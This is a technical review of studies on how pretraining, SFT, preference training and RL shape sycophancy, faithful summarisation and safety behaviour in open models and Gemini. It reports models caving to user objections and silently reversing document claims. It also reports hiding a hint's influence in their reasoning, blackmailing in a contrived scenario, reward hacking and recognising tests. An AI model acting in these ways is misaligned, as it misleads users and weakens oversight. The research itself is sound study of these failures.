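| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the SFT checkpoint has at least 92% of the preference-trained checkpoint's score. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. It lowered four others and left one unchanged, so the average change over all nine is 0.3 points. The researchers conclude that most sycophancy comes from pretraining and SFT, and that preference training has a small, inconsistent effect.

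Tülu's base model, before any post-training, already has 78% of the DPO checkpoint's score on the Perez benchmark, so the 92% figure, which is measured from zero, is weaker than it sounds. The score rose 19.9 points from the base model to the DPO checkpoint, and DPO contributed 7.2 of them, more than a third. OLMo 3's largest rise on that benchmark, 11.7 points, came from the RLVR stage, after preference training.

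The measured effect of SFT also depends on which earlier model it is compared with. SFT more than doubled SmolLM3's sycophancy rate on SycEval, from 24.5% after mid-training to 53.4%. The rate before mid-training was 65.9%, so a comparison that skips mid-training makes it look as if SFT reduced sycophancy.

ELEPHANT gives the clearest evidence that SFT increases sycophancy. When people asked for advice, OLMo 3's base model comforted them in 26% of its answers, the SFT checkpoint in 84% and the DPO checkpoint in 90%, compared with 19% for human advisers. Many of the base model's answers were incoherent, and it comforted people in 47% of the coherent ones, which still leaves a large jump at SFT. It is less clear how much of that jump is sycophancy, because comforting someone is sycophantic only if it makes the advice worse, and the benchmark doesn't check that. Part of the rise may be the polite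 manner that SFT is meant to teach.

To trace sycophancy to its source in the training data, the researchers also found a direction in each model's activations that separates agreeing with the user from disagreeing, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. SFT and preference data scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model all came from SFT.

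This evidence is weak. For OLMo and Tülu, the highest-scoring dataset consists of math word problems about named people. The direction came from prompts that open with a personal biography, so it may partly detect text about named people. Steering OLMo's activations along the direction barely increased its sycophancy. Counting examples is also a poor guide to the effect of DPO, which learns from the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer. In all three families, the chosen answers scored higher.

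Even if SFT accounts for most of a model's sycophancy, preference learning could still be the original source, because preference-trained models wrote much of the SFT data. The researchers acknowledge that they can't measure this influence. Repeating the experiment with SFT answers written only by people would help settle whether preference learning is the source.

### How far a claim moves a model

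A model's answer changes only if the user's influence outweighs the model's confidence in its own answer. Yao and colleagues measured the two separately in 13 checkpoints from five families of 7- or 8-billion-parameter models. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer letter.

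Let $\hat a$ be the model's answer when nobody suggests anything, and $x$ the answer that the added sentence names. The gap is the lead of $\hat a$ over $x$ in log-probability. With $p_0$ for the probabilities without the suggestion and $p_s$ for those with it,

$$\text{gap}_0 = \log\frac{p_0(\hat a)}{p_0(x)}, \qquad \text{gap}_s = \log\frac{p_s(\hat a)}{p_s(x)}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}_s$$

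The push is how much of the lead the suggestion removed. A flip occurs when $x$ becomes the model's answer, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap. Here are two invented models facing the same wrong suggestion:

| | Correct answer | Suggested answer | Other answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no suggestion | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Base model, with suggestion | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.16 | −0.5 |
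| Chat model, no suggestion | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 4.6 |
| Chat model, with suggestion | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1.6 |

The push from the suggestion is 1.0 for the base model and 3.0 for the chat model, but only the base model changed its answer. A benchmark that counts changed answers would rate the chat model as less sycophantic.

Real models show the same pattern. Post-training increased the typical lead of a model's top answer over its runner-up by a factor of 2 to 20, while accuracy on most of the tests changed by only a few points. The finished models changed their answers less often than their base models did, even though the suggestion pushed them at least as strongly. Their confidence makes them as resistant to correction when they are wrong as to bad advice when they are right.

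Yao and colleagues then varied who made the claim. Every base model gave more weight to a professor's claim than to that of a stranger described as almost always wrong. The researchers made ten such comparisons on four datasets, including one between an insistent user and a hesitant one. In 196 of 200 cases, the base model and the finished model trained from it favoured the same side. The researchers conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining.

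That is convincing for the order of the sources but less so for the amount of deference. In three of the five model families, the differences between sources grew several-fold during post-training. Much of the effect also has little to do with deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses no answer, had at least half the effect of a professor's statement.

### Objections in conversation

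The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Base models mostly kept their answers. In nearly every group of questions they gave up at most about 20%, and they gave up almost none of the answers they had held most firmly. Every finished model gave up its answers more often than its base model did. The finished models gave up more than 50% of their loosely held answers and, depending on the model, 6% to 52% of the most firmly held fifth.

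The models already gave way to bare objections after SFT. In the Tülu 3 family, the SFT checkpoint gave way most often and DPO lowered the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose at every stage. Post-training as a whole seems to create this tendency, but neither SFT nor DPO consistently adds the most to it.

Objections that named a wrong answer were much more effective at getting models to change their answers. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", the post-trained checkpoints switched on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The same sentence placed before the question changed only 12% to 52% of their answers. At every stage after the base, OLMo 2 switched every time, even on its highest-confidence answers, so its response no longer depended on its confidence. Qwen2.5's chat model was an exception and kept about three quarters of its highest-confidence answers.

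Base models can also change their answers after this kind of objection. Llama 3.1's base model switched on about half of the questions, regardless of how confident it had been in its first answer. The evidence on base models in conversation is limited because only three of the four kept answering with a letter in the second turn. Yao and colleagues read only the first letter of each answer, so the results may not apply to models that reason before they reply.

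### 741 checkpoints

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 chains of training from early pretraining to the finished model, with 741 checkpoints in all. Their questions were mostly short moral stories, such as one about a person who bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, "wrong" or "acceptable", and then had the user object. Every checkpoint was therefore tested on the same first answers, whether or not it would have given them itself.

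They also included a neutral reply as a control, in which the user only mentions having looked at the question again. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B reversed 46% of the planted verdicts after this reply. SycEval has no such control, so some of the high rates it gives for base models may reflect unstable answers rather than sycophancy.

Huang and Cai measured capitulation as how much more often a model reversed its answer when the user stated the opposite opinion. In OLMo 3 7B, capitulation rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps of mid-training, just as examples of instructions and answers entered the data. In Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, it stayed low throughout pretraining and rose from 10 to 27 points during supervised fine-tuning. Across 29 chains, it typically changed by 11 points, up or down, between the base and finished models.

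These results seem to contradict Yao and colleagues, who found that base models hold firm in conversation. The wording of the objections explains a good part of the difference. A user who states the opposite opinion names the other verdict, and Llama's base model also gave way when Yao and colleagues named an alternative. When the user objected without naming a verdict, OLMo 3's capitulation was about zero after the first 2,000 steps of mid-training and 17 points after another 2,000. A planted answer may also be harder for a model to defend than its own, and the OLMo 3 base model had been trained on instruction data.

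The direction of the effect also depended on subject matter. Post-training of OLMo 3 7B Instruct lowered capitulation on the moral stories but raised it on factual claims, from 39 to 50 points, or from 26 to 49 when the researchers used the model's own chat format.

Huang and Cai's most original finding is about which questions a model gives way on. In the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised the probability of a reversal from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes 3, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's own chat model, which is built on the same Llama 3.1 8B base. They then tested how well each earlier checkpoint's pattern of giving way across 240 stories predicted the finished model's, beyond what its answers without pressure already predicted. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, OLMo 3 7B Instruct's base scored about 0.1, its SFT checkpoint 0.53 and its DPO checkpoint 0.92.

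An auditor with access to earlier checkpoints could use them to predict where the finished model will be most sensitive to pressure. Results from the DPO checkpoint of Tülu 3 70B identified 90% of the stories on which the finished model was most sensitive. Results from a different chat model with the same base identified 50%, and a random choice would identify 20%. So two models with the same average sycophancy can be sensitive on quite different stories, depending on how they were post-trained.

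A training route combines data, objective and chance, so the pattern can't be attributed to a method. Huang and Cai did not repeat any training runs, but Chang and colleagues' jailbreak results make chance an unlikely explanation for differences this large. Changing only the post-training seed hardly altered which requests succeeded, though that was a different behaviour in smaller models. Five versions of OLMo 3 hint at an effect of method. They were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT, and the base model predicted their patterns much better, with scores from 0.33 to 0.94. That fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning changes a model less than SFT does, though these versions also had very different training data.

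### The same two checkpoints under seven tests

Blank and colleagues found that DPO more than doubled how often OLMo 3 7B gave in to objections, which seems incompatible with preference learning playing only a minor role. The table shows seven sycophancy tests of the same model. The top two rows are from Blank and colleagues and the rest are from *Don't Blame The Preferences*.

| Percentage of answers that were sycophantic | After SFT | After DPO |
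|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer; the objection names no alternative | 12.5 | 31.6 |
| Abandons a correct answer; the objection names a wrong one | 97.5 | 96.7 |
| Accepts a wrong answer in mathematics (SycEval) | 46.9 | 53.5 |
| Accepts a wrong answer in medicine (SycEval) | 86.7 | 82.2 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion (Perez) | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| Comforts a user whom others judged to be in the wrong (ELEPHANT) | 74.0 | 87.6 |
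| Accepts that user's premise (ELEPHANT) | 87.7 | 70.5 |

DPO raised four of the scores and lowered three, with changes from −17 to +19 points. Both groups tested the same published SFT and DPO versions, so differences between checkpoints can't explain the disagreement.

Judging errors can't explain much of the gap between the two studies either. Blank and colleagues read the letter of each answer, while SycEval uses a language model to judge whether a free-form answer is correct. Suppose this judge misses a share $a$ of real changes of answer and wrongly reports a change in a share $b$ of the other cases. A true difference $d$ between two checkpoints then appears as $(1-a-b)\,d$. For such errors to shrink Blank and colleagues' 19 points to the 3 points that SycEval found overall, $a+b$ would have to be about 0.83, which would make the judge nearly useless. Unreadable replies also matter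 little. If every unreadable reply from the DPO checkpoint had kept the correct answer, the checkpoint's sycophancy rate would still be about 30%.

The wording of the objections explains far more. Every challenge in SycEval names a wrong answer, sometimes with a claim of expertise or an invented citation. The effect of DPO also disappeared in Blank and colleagues' results when they named a wrong answer. Half of SycEval's challenges come before the question in a new conversation, so they aren't objections. The benchmark therefore mixes the two behaviours that Yao and colleagues found to have different origins, and it omits the bare objections to which DPO made OLMo 3 most vulnerable.

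Results for Tülu 3 suggest that the lack of room to rise above 97.5% on the named-answer test is not the full explanation. Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint gave way to 11.4% of bare objections and 71.4% of those that named a wrong answer. After DPO on answers from the two Qwen models, the rate for bare objections rose to 27.0%, while the rate for named answers fell to 59.7%, even though it had plenty of room to rise.

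The questions and answer formats also differed, and their effect is harder to judge. Blank and colleagues gave every model the same easy questions and required a single-letter answer. SycEval uses the questions each checkpoint initially answered correctly, so the set differs between checkpoints, and it lets models write out their reasoning. Nobody has yet tested these two checkpoints with bare objections while keeping SycEval's questions and free-form answers. The checkpoints are public, so this test would take little effort, and it would separate the effect of the wording from that of the format.

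### Which stage looks responsible

For OLMo 3, which training stage appears to add the most sycophancy depends largely on the test. When the user objects without giving a reason, DPO looks like the main cause, since the SFT checkpoint's score is only 40% of the DPO checkpoint's. When the user asks for advice, most of the increase comes at SFT. When the user states an opinion, the base model already scores well above neutral, and the largest rise comes from RLVR. These results are all valid, but each test defines sycophancy differently.

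DPO made Tülu 3 less likely to give way in Blank and colleagues' tests, on SycEval, and when Yao and colleagues used a bare objection. Three groups with different questions and scoring found this, so the effect is probably real. But it depends on Tülu's data, since the Qwen answers had the opposite effect on bare objections. A claim that preference learning does or doesn't cause sycophancy therefore has to specify both the kind of pressure and the preference data.

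## Faithful reporting measured at each training stage of open models

Some tasks require a model to repeat a claim whether or not it is true. A clinical note should record the symptoms a patient described, and a summary of a study should give the study's conclusion. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues tested whether Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 do this at each post-training stage. The checkpoints scored almost the same when they had no reason to dispute the claim, but very differently when they did.

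### One document with two conclusions

The researchers built 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words, that present a claim as the finding of a large study by several institutions. The documents in a pair differ only in whether the claim agrees or conflicts with what a model is likely to believe. The model being tested summarises each document in one sentence, and a judge model, Qwen2.5 32B, classifies the summary.

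In one pair, the agreeing document concludes that infants should sleep on their backs, and the conflicting document concludes that they sleep best and most safely on their stomachs. Here are some possible summaries of the conflicting document (the wording is invented):

| Summary | Classification |
|---|---|
| A large study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. | Faithful |
| The same sentence, then a separate note that it contradicts medical advice | Faithful, with a disclaimer |
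| A study claims that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. | Unfaithful: hedged |
| A large study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their backs. | Unfaithful: silent inversion |

Refusals, inserted words such as "falsely", and corrections added to the summary also count as unfaithful. Silent inversion is the worst outcome for readers, because they end up believing the opposite of what the study found.

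The FaithGap is the percentage of agreeing documents summarised faithfully minus the percentage of conflicting ones. A pair adds to the gap if the model is faithful only to the agreeing document, and subtracts from it if the model is faithful only to the conflicting one. The DPO checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B did the former on 276 pairs and the latter on 31, so

$$\text{FaithGap} = \frac{276-31}{940} = 26.1\text{ points}$$

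The pairs cover safety topics, namely health and scientific misinformation and social stereotypes (386 pairs); facts and mathematics (248); and contested questions, such as whether the multiverse is a proper scientific hypothesis (306). The contested questions serve as a control, since a model should have no firm belief about them.

### The gap after each stage

Each cell gives the figures after SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order:

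| | Faithful to agreeing documents (%) | Faithful to conflicting documents (%) | FaithGap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 95.9 → 96.2 → 96.4 | 89.6 → 70.1 → 73.2 | 6.3 → 26.1 → 23.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 97.1 → 96.7 → 96.6 | 92.9 → 65.5 → 65.2 | 4.2 → 31.2 → 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 99.3 → 98.1 → 98.4 | 94.3 → 86.8 → 86.8 | 5.0 → 11.3 → 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 98.9 → 96.6 → 96.9 | 86.6 → 71.9 → 75.9 | 12.3 → 24.7 → 21.0 |

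The gap grew at the DPO stage in all four models, by much more than the choice of documents could explain. RLVR partly reversed this growth in two models, narrowing the gap by 2.9 points in Tülu 3 8B and 3.7 points in OLMo 3 32B, and barely changed it in the other two. Both reductions may be due to chance, because the margin of error on such a change is about 4.5 points if the two checkpoints' results are treated as independent.

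DPO increased Tülu 3 70B's gap most on safety topics, from 7.5 to 63.4 points. The gap rose from 5.7 to 21.0 points on facts and mathematics and stayed near zero on contested questions. Silent inversions rose from 6.2% to 46.9% of the model's summaries of conflicting safety documents, while hedged summaries rose from 2.3% to 4.9%.

On safety topics, the 70B model's failures were seven times as common after DPO as after SFT, but the share that were silent inversions rose only from about two thirds to about three quarters. Zahraei and colleagues describe this as a shift from visible hedging to invisible reversal, though the mix of failures changed little.

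The 46.9% also depends on a single line of the prompt. Without the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", the DPO checkpoint silently inverted 27.2% of these documents and openly labelled the claim as false in 17.4%, up from about 7%. The overall FaithGap fell only slightly, from 31.2 to 27.9 points.

### Training without safety data

To test whether safety training causes the gap, the researchers reran Tülu 3's SFT and DPO stages from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They did this once with all the data and once without the examples a classifier had marked as safety-related, repeating other examples to keep the amount of training the same.

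| FaithGap (points) | After SFT | After DPO | Added by DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All topics, full data | 9.7 | 21.8 | 12.1 |
| All topics, no safety data | 8.7 | 20.2 | 11.5 |
| Safety topics, full data | 17.1 | 40.4 | 23.3 |
| Safety topics, no safety data | 14.9 | 32.9 | 18.0 |
| Facts and mathematics, full data | 10.0 | 20.8 | 10.8 |
| Facts and mathematics, no safety data | 10.3 | 25.0 | 14.7 |

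SFT accounts for a little over 40% of the final gap with either dataset, so DPO is not the only cause. That share assumes that the base model starts with no gap, which the researchers didn't check. In the released Tülu 3 8B checkpoints, the SFT gap is only about a quarter of the DPO gap, so it's uncertain how much each stage contributes. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) suggests that models learn to rely less on text the user supplies because many SFT examples don't require it. This may be one way SFT contributes to the gap.

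Removing safety data left four fifths of the FaithGap on safety topics, which supports a weaker claim than that of Zahraei and colleagues, who call the data a primary driver of unfaithfulness on those topics. The filter clearly worked, since the DPO model's score on safety benchmarks fell from 80.1 to 48.4. Some of the remaining gap could come from the answers left in the training data, if safety-trained models wrote them. With one run per condition, a difference of a few points could also be due to the random seed.

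### Why DPO might widen the gap

The researchers hypothesise that people or judges who want "harmless and helpful" answers mark faithful summaries of objectionable documents as rejected. DPO would then penalise a model much more for passing on a bad claim than for summarising badly. The DPO loss does not itself create this asymmetry, so it would have to come from the preference pairs.

The known details of the preference pairs don't fit this very well. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o rate answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not for harmlessness. A faithful summary of a false document might lose marks for truthfulness, but it should gain them for following instructions. In half of OLMo 3's main DPO data, the preferred answer was simply the one from the larger of two Qwen models.

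Larger models may correct sources more often. The FaithGap was 7.2 points for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and 26.1 for the 70B version. If Qwen's models follow the same pattern, DPO could transfer this tendency, as Blank and colleagues describe for sycophancy, even without training pairs about false documents. Measuring the two Qwen models' FaithGaps would be an easy first check.

Zahraei and colleagues also scored pairs of faithful and unfaithful answers with the reward model released alongside Tülu 3. It scored the faithful answer higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions and 78.6% on safety topics, so it doesn't generally reward unfaithfulness. Its scores also don't match the finished 8B model's behaviour topic by topic. On plain factual errors, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth, it scored the faithful answer higher in only 23.1% of pairs, yet the 8B model summarised 67.3%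 of those documents faithfully. On the two sets of social stereotypes, it scored the faithful answer higher in 71.6% and 93.9% of pairs, but the 8B model was faithful only 50.0% of the time. This evidence is indirect because DPO doesn't use a reward model.

A further experiment reran the DPO stage on 1,119 pairs in which the chosen answer was a faithful summary of a conflicting document. The resulting model had a gap of 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the official DPO checkpoint under the same prompt and 6.3 for the SFT checkpoint from which both started. Training on these pairs therefore did not make the model more faithful than it was after SFT. The gap may be smaller than the official checkpoint's partly because the model was trained on far fewer pairs than the roughly 271,000 used in the official stage.

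### Other tasks and other tests

The researchers repeated the test with other instructions on the same documents. The table shows how many points DPO added to the FaithGap:

| | Summary | Reasoning, then summary | Answer a question | Does the document support the claim? | Copy out the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | +19.8 | +2.5 | −3.1 | +3.2 | +10.9 |
| Tülu 3 70B | +27.0 | +10.8 | +22.1 | +3.4 | +1.5 |
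| OLMo 3 7B | +6.3 | +6.1 | +3.3 | +4.4 | −2.9 |
| OLMo 3 32B | +12.4 | +8.6 | +11.0 | +19.1 | −0.6 |

DPO widened the gap in 17 of the 20 cells, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the task. For Tülu 3 8B, most of the effect disappears if the model reasons before summarising, because reasoning raised the SFT checkpoint's gap from 6.3 to 19.1 points. The DPO checkpoint did not improve much.

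Tests of OLMo 3's honesty also give conflicting results for the later training stages. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) gave the 32B model questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The SFT checkpoint's reasoning often reached the right answer, noted the conflict with the hint and stated that it was going with the hint anyway. After DPO, the model followed the hint less often but concealed the hint's influence more, and RLVR didn't restore the earlier openness.

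By contrast, *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports that a larger share of the 7B model's claims were factually supported after DPO than after SFT, and that RLVR raised this share further. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, over post-training as a whole, models' explanations of their own answers became more useful for predicting their behaviour. An evaluator who averaged these tests into one honesty score might see little change between stages.

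### How far to trust the measurements

A judge model might wrongly reject a faithful summary of a false claim because the claim contradicts what the model has learned. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same Qwen judge on grading answers against deliberately wrong references. On one set of questions, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 66.4% when the wrong reference was chosen at random, but only from 93.6% to 90.5% when it was plausible.

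Such a bias would inflate every FaithGap, but it is unlikely to explain the rise after DPO. To explain that rise, the judge would have to be biased mainly against the DPO checkpoint's style, because it accepted 92.9% of the Tülu 3 70B SFT checkpoint's summaries of conflicting documents. Five human annotators checked 100 classifications, and their majority agreed with the judge every time on whether a summary was faithful, but all 100 outputs came from one model.

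Each model wrote only one summary per document, taking the most probable token at every step. This removes the randomness of sampling but does not show how close the model was to writing a different summary. A small shift in probabilities could therefore change many summaries at once. To measure such shifts, the researchers compared the probabilities that successive OLMo 3 7B checkpoints gave to a fixed set of summaries. On safety topics, the preference for faithful summaries dipped at DPO and ended below the base model's, while on the other topics it ended above the base model's.

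All four sequences of checkpoints come from one developer, the Allen Institute for AI. As in the sycophancy tests, the data changed along with the objective. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* notes that SFT for OLMo 3 7B Instruct starts from the reasoning version's SFT checkpoint, so "after SFT" for that model means after two rounds of SFT.

### When correcting a source is a fault

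In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave models a false statement and then had them complete a fact, such as which sport Lionel Messi plays. When the statement was a single sentence, the base version of Llama 3.2 3B followed it 67.5% of the time and the chat version 26.3%. Pandere and colleagues regard the chat model's resistance as good calibration, which is reasonable when the task is to state a fact. But the reader of a summary wants to know what the document says, and may be trying to judge whether it is reliable.

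Some of what the test counts as unfaithful looks like good practice, even in a summary. Under the judge's instructions, "according to the document" counts as hedging, though a careful editor might insist on that phrase for a dubious study. Silent inversion is much harder to defend, and DPO increased it too, from 2.8% to 23.9% across all conflicting documents in Tülu 3 70B and from 4.6% to 11.3% in OLMo 3 32B.

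Those rates probably don't carry over to everyday text. When seven finished models summarised 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, their most common failure was hedging, and they silently inverted the claim in 2 of 4,592 responses.

### Building tests in pairs

A normal summarisation benchmark consists mostly of documents that no model would dispute, so Tülu 3 70B's SFT and DPO checkpoints would score about the same on it, at 97.1% and 96.7%. Their scores differ by 27 points on the conflicting documents. The DPO checkpoint is not simply worse at summarising, because the two score about the same on the agreeing documents.

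A pair of documents isolates a cause only if the two differ in one respect. Two documents that give the determinant of a matrix as −1 and as 11 differ only in truth. A document saying that race doesn't determine character and one that insults Black people also differ in offensiveness, so the gap on stereotypes mixes disagreement with reluctance to repeat an insult. Adding true but unwelcome claims would help separate the two.

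Asking each checkpoint in a neutral setting whether it believes the claim would also help, much as Liang and colleagues measured their shopping assistants' beliefs. The pairs here are based on what is true or widely accepted rather than on each checkpoint's own beliefs. If DPO made a model more certain of its facts, the gap could grow even if the model still treated sources it disagrees with the same way.

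The gap should be reported with the two rates behind it, because very different rates can produce the same gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of about 32 points both with and without written reasoning. Without reasoning, it was faithful to 99.0% of agreeing documents and 66.7% of conflicting ones. With reasoning, those rates fell to 42.4% and 10.3%, because it often treated even true documents as suspect.

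A paired test works well for showing that two checkpoints differ, but it can't identify how an unfamiliar model was trained. OLMo 3 32B had a larger gap after SFT alone (12.3 points) than OLMo 3 7B had after DPO (11.3), and Meta's finished Llama 3.1 8B chat model, which also went through preference learning, had a gap of only 7.2.

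## Production models compared before and after reinforcement learning

Unlike the Allen Institute for AI, companies with the largest commercial models don't release intermediate checkpoints, so normally only their own staff can compare their models with and without reinforcement learning (RL). Google DeepMind's interpretability team did this in 2026 and found very little difference in safety-related behaviour. By contrast, when OpenAI changed the rewards for GPT-4o in April 2025, the model became so sycophantic that the company withdrew the update within days.

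### Gemini with only supervised fine-tuning

For Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026), the researchers took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and ran SFT on them with Gemini's own SFT data. They compared the results with the production models, which had also been through RL and any other later stages. The comparison covered five kinds of test:

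| Test | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| ODCV, a benchmark for AI agents | How often an agent breaks constraints while pursuing a target |
| Alignment dilemmas, each in a single prompt | Wrong decisions, and signs that the model knew it was in a test |
| Refusals | Refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful, and unsafe answers to harmful ones |
| Reward hacking | Cheating on a programming problem scored by a timing script that the model can't edit |
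| 50,000 random user prompts from AI Studio, Google's site for developers | Various behaviours in the model's reasoning and answers |

The SFT-only and production versions had "remarkably similar" results across these tests, although the researchers had expected them to differ. They concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-related properties, and they plan to focus on SFT to improve those properties. They don't extend the claim to other companies' models, and they warn that it may not hold for later versions of Gemini. Google has since moved on to a new generation, which its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers.

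Each pair shares a pretrained model, so this comparison is more direct than those outsiders can make between commercial models. The error bars account for noise in the tests but not for differences between training runs. Chance variation between runs could hide a real effect on one test, but it is unlikely to hide effects on most of the tests in two models.

The user prompts are the most realistic of the five tests and also the hardest to interpret. A language model judged the answers, and the researchers think many of the answers it flagged were innocent. As a hypothetical example, suppose one model misbehaves in 0.1% of its answers and the other in 0.3%, and the judge also flags 2% of the innocent answers. The measured rates would be about 2.1% and 2.3%. Even 50,000 prompts would barely distinguish that difference from chance, although the second model misbehaves three times as often.

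### What the match could mean

The simplest explanation, and the one the researchers give, is that Gemini's later training has little overall effect on these behaviours. The title attributes the behaviours to SFT, but the evidence doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining. Doing so would require the models' scores from before SFT, which one commenter asked about.

A small overall effect could also be the sum of larger ones that cancel out. For example, one reward might make a model more willing to cheat while another makes it less willing. Comparing the model only at the start and end of RL measures just the combined effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common during RL.

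Another commenter suggested that Google's post-training team may be bad at using RL for safety, in which case the match would reflect Google's rewards rather than RL itself. The commenter compared Gemini to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in 2023 for its hostile replies. They attributed Sydney's behaviour to RL that taught it to follow instructions and refuse some requests but did little else. Someone else pointed out that the writer Gwern had blamed the same behaviour on SFT without any RL. Both the commenter and Gwern were guessing at Sydney's training from its behaviour.

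The tests may also miss the behaviours that RL changes. The alignment dilemmas came from a version of Petri, an automated auditing tool, that the researchers had cut down to single prompts. Single prompts can't show whether a model gives way when a user objects in the next turn, which is where DPO had its clearest effect on OLMo 3's sycophancy. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, which covers Google DeepMind's safety research, Shah and Farquhar (2026) consider automated audits easy to carry out but of uncertain value for the most serious risks. In their view, tests that could catch a deliberately deceptive model would be far more valuable but seem extremely hard to build.

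They also report that Gemini may behave worse when it recognises a test, because it takes the test to be measuring strategic skill. The SFT-only and production models showed signs of recognising the dilemmas about equally often, so different rates of recognition probably aren't masking a difference in behaviour on the dilemmas. But the two versions could still respond differently once they recognise a test.

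Commenters asked two further questions about what the researchers meant by SFT. One was whether it covered only ordinary example answers or everything trained with the SFT loss, such as imitating a model that has been given special instructions. The other was whether the data and settings were exactly those used for the production models. If SFT includes most of Gemini's post-training, it is less surprising that the remaining stages add little.

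### Traits inherited from a teacher model

Gemini's SFT data may also carry the effects of earlier RL, as model-written answers can. The same team's next post, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026), is relevant here because it examines three traits of Gemini models trained only with SFT: they blackmail people in a contrived scenario, doubt that the year is 2026, and express negative emotion when a user keeps telling them they are wrong.

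The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and had different models answer them. They then trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set of answers. Flash learned the blackmail and the doubts about the date from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not from the original Olmo answers, which came from the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Both sets used the same prompts, so the difference must come from the answers. Answers from two other models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, supported this conclusion. Negative emotion was an exception, since it fell when the prompts changed and depended little on which model wrote the answers.

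Simply removing the suspicious examples didn't work. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, the answer by Gemini or the one in the Olmo data mentioned a date. The researchers replaced or removed the answers to these prompts and trained again:

| Answers to the 734 prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Does the model doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| Removed | Gemini's | Yes |
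| Removed | Olmo's | No |

Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 role-play prompts. The researchers think that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays roles, and that a student that learns to role-play also learns to blackmail. Blackmail spread even more easily than the doubts about the date. Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts that one of the models had refused were enough to increase it.

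Blank and colleagues similarly found that removing tens of thousands of suspicious pairs from preference data didn't reduce sycophancy. In both cases the trait seems to be spread thinly through all of the teacher's outputs. In the Gemini experiment, giving the model better answers to imitate worked, but removing answers without replacing them did not.

If earlier, fully trained Gemini models wrote much of Gemini's SFT data, some behaviour that appears to come from SFT in the first comparison may have begun with RL a generation earlier. The researchers say that once developers have given a teacher model a behaviour, for example through RL, they can pass it on more easily. But they didn't trace how Gemini 3.1 Pro got its traits, so an origin in earlier RL remains only a possibility.

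Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a later experiment in which Gemini 3 Flash was trained on documents saying that Gemini has certain values, then on invented chats in which it acted on them. Training on the chats instilled the values robustly, including on unfamiliar inputs. Supervised fine-tuning can clearly have a strong effect on Gemini's behaviour, but this doesn't imply that reinforcement learning has a weak effect.

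### Models whose scores changed during RL

RL did change alignment scores in a model that OpenAI trained for research. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) follows a model about the size of o4-mini through SFT and then RLVR on mathematics, coding and questions that require reasoning, with no safety training. The researchers made three versions of the model. In an extra stage before SFT, one trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, another on the same number about systems that behave badly, and the third on neither.

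The seven chat tests included compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in conversations taken from real ChatGPT traffic, and willingness to remove safety checks. As RL went on, scores improved on every test except blackmail. RL had a larger effect than the choice of documents, both in chat and when the models acted as agents. On multiple-choice questions that closely resembled the documents, however, the three versions remained clearly different, and RL left the scores of two of them unchanged or slightly lower.

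This result may differ from Gemini's because the models had different starting points. The OpenAI model had learned nothing about safety during SFT, so it had plenty of room to improve, while Gemini's scores after SFT were already close to those of the finished model. The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. OpenAI's researchers suggest that training on documents about alignment might make a model better at recognising tests rather than better behaved, and the same could be true of RL that improves its reasoning.

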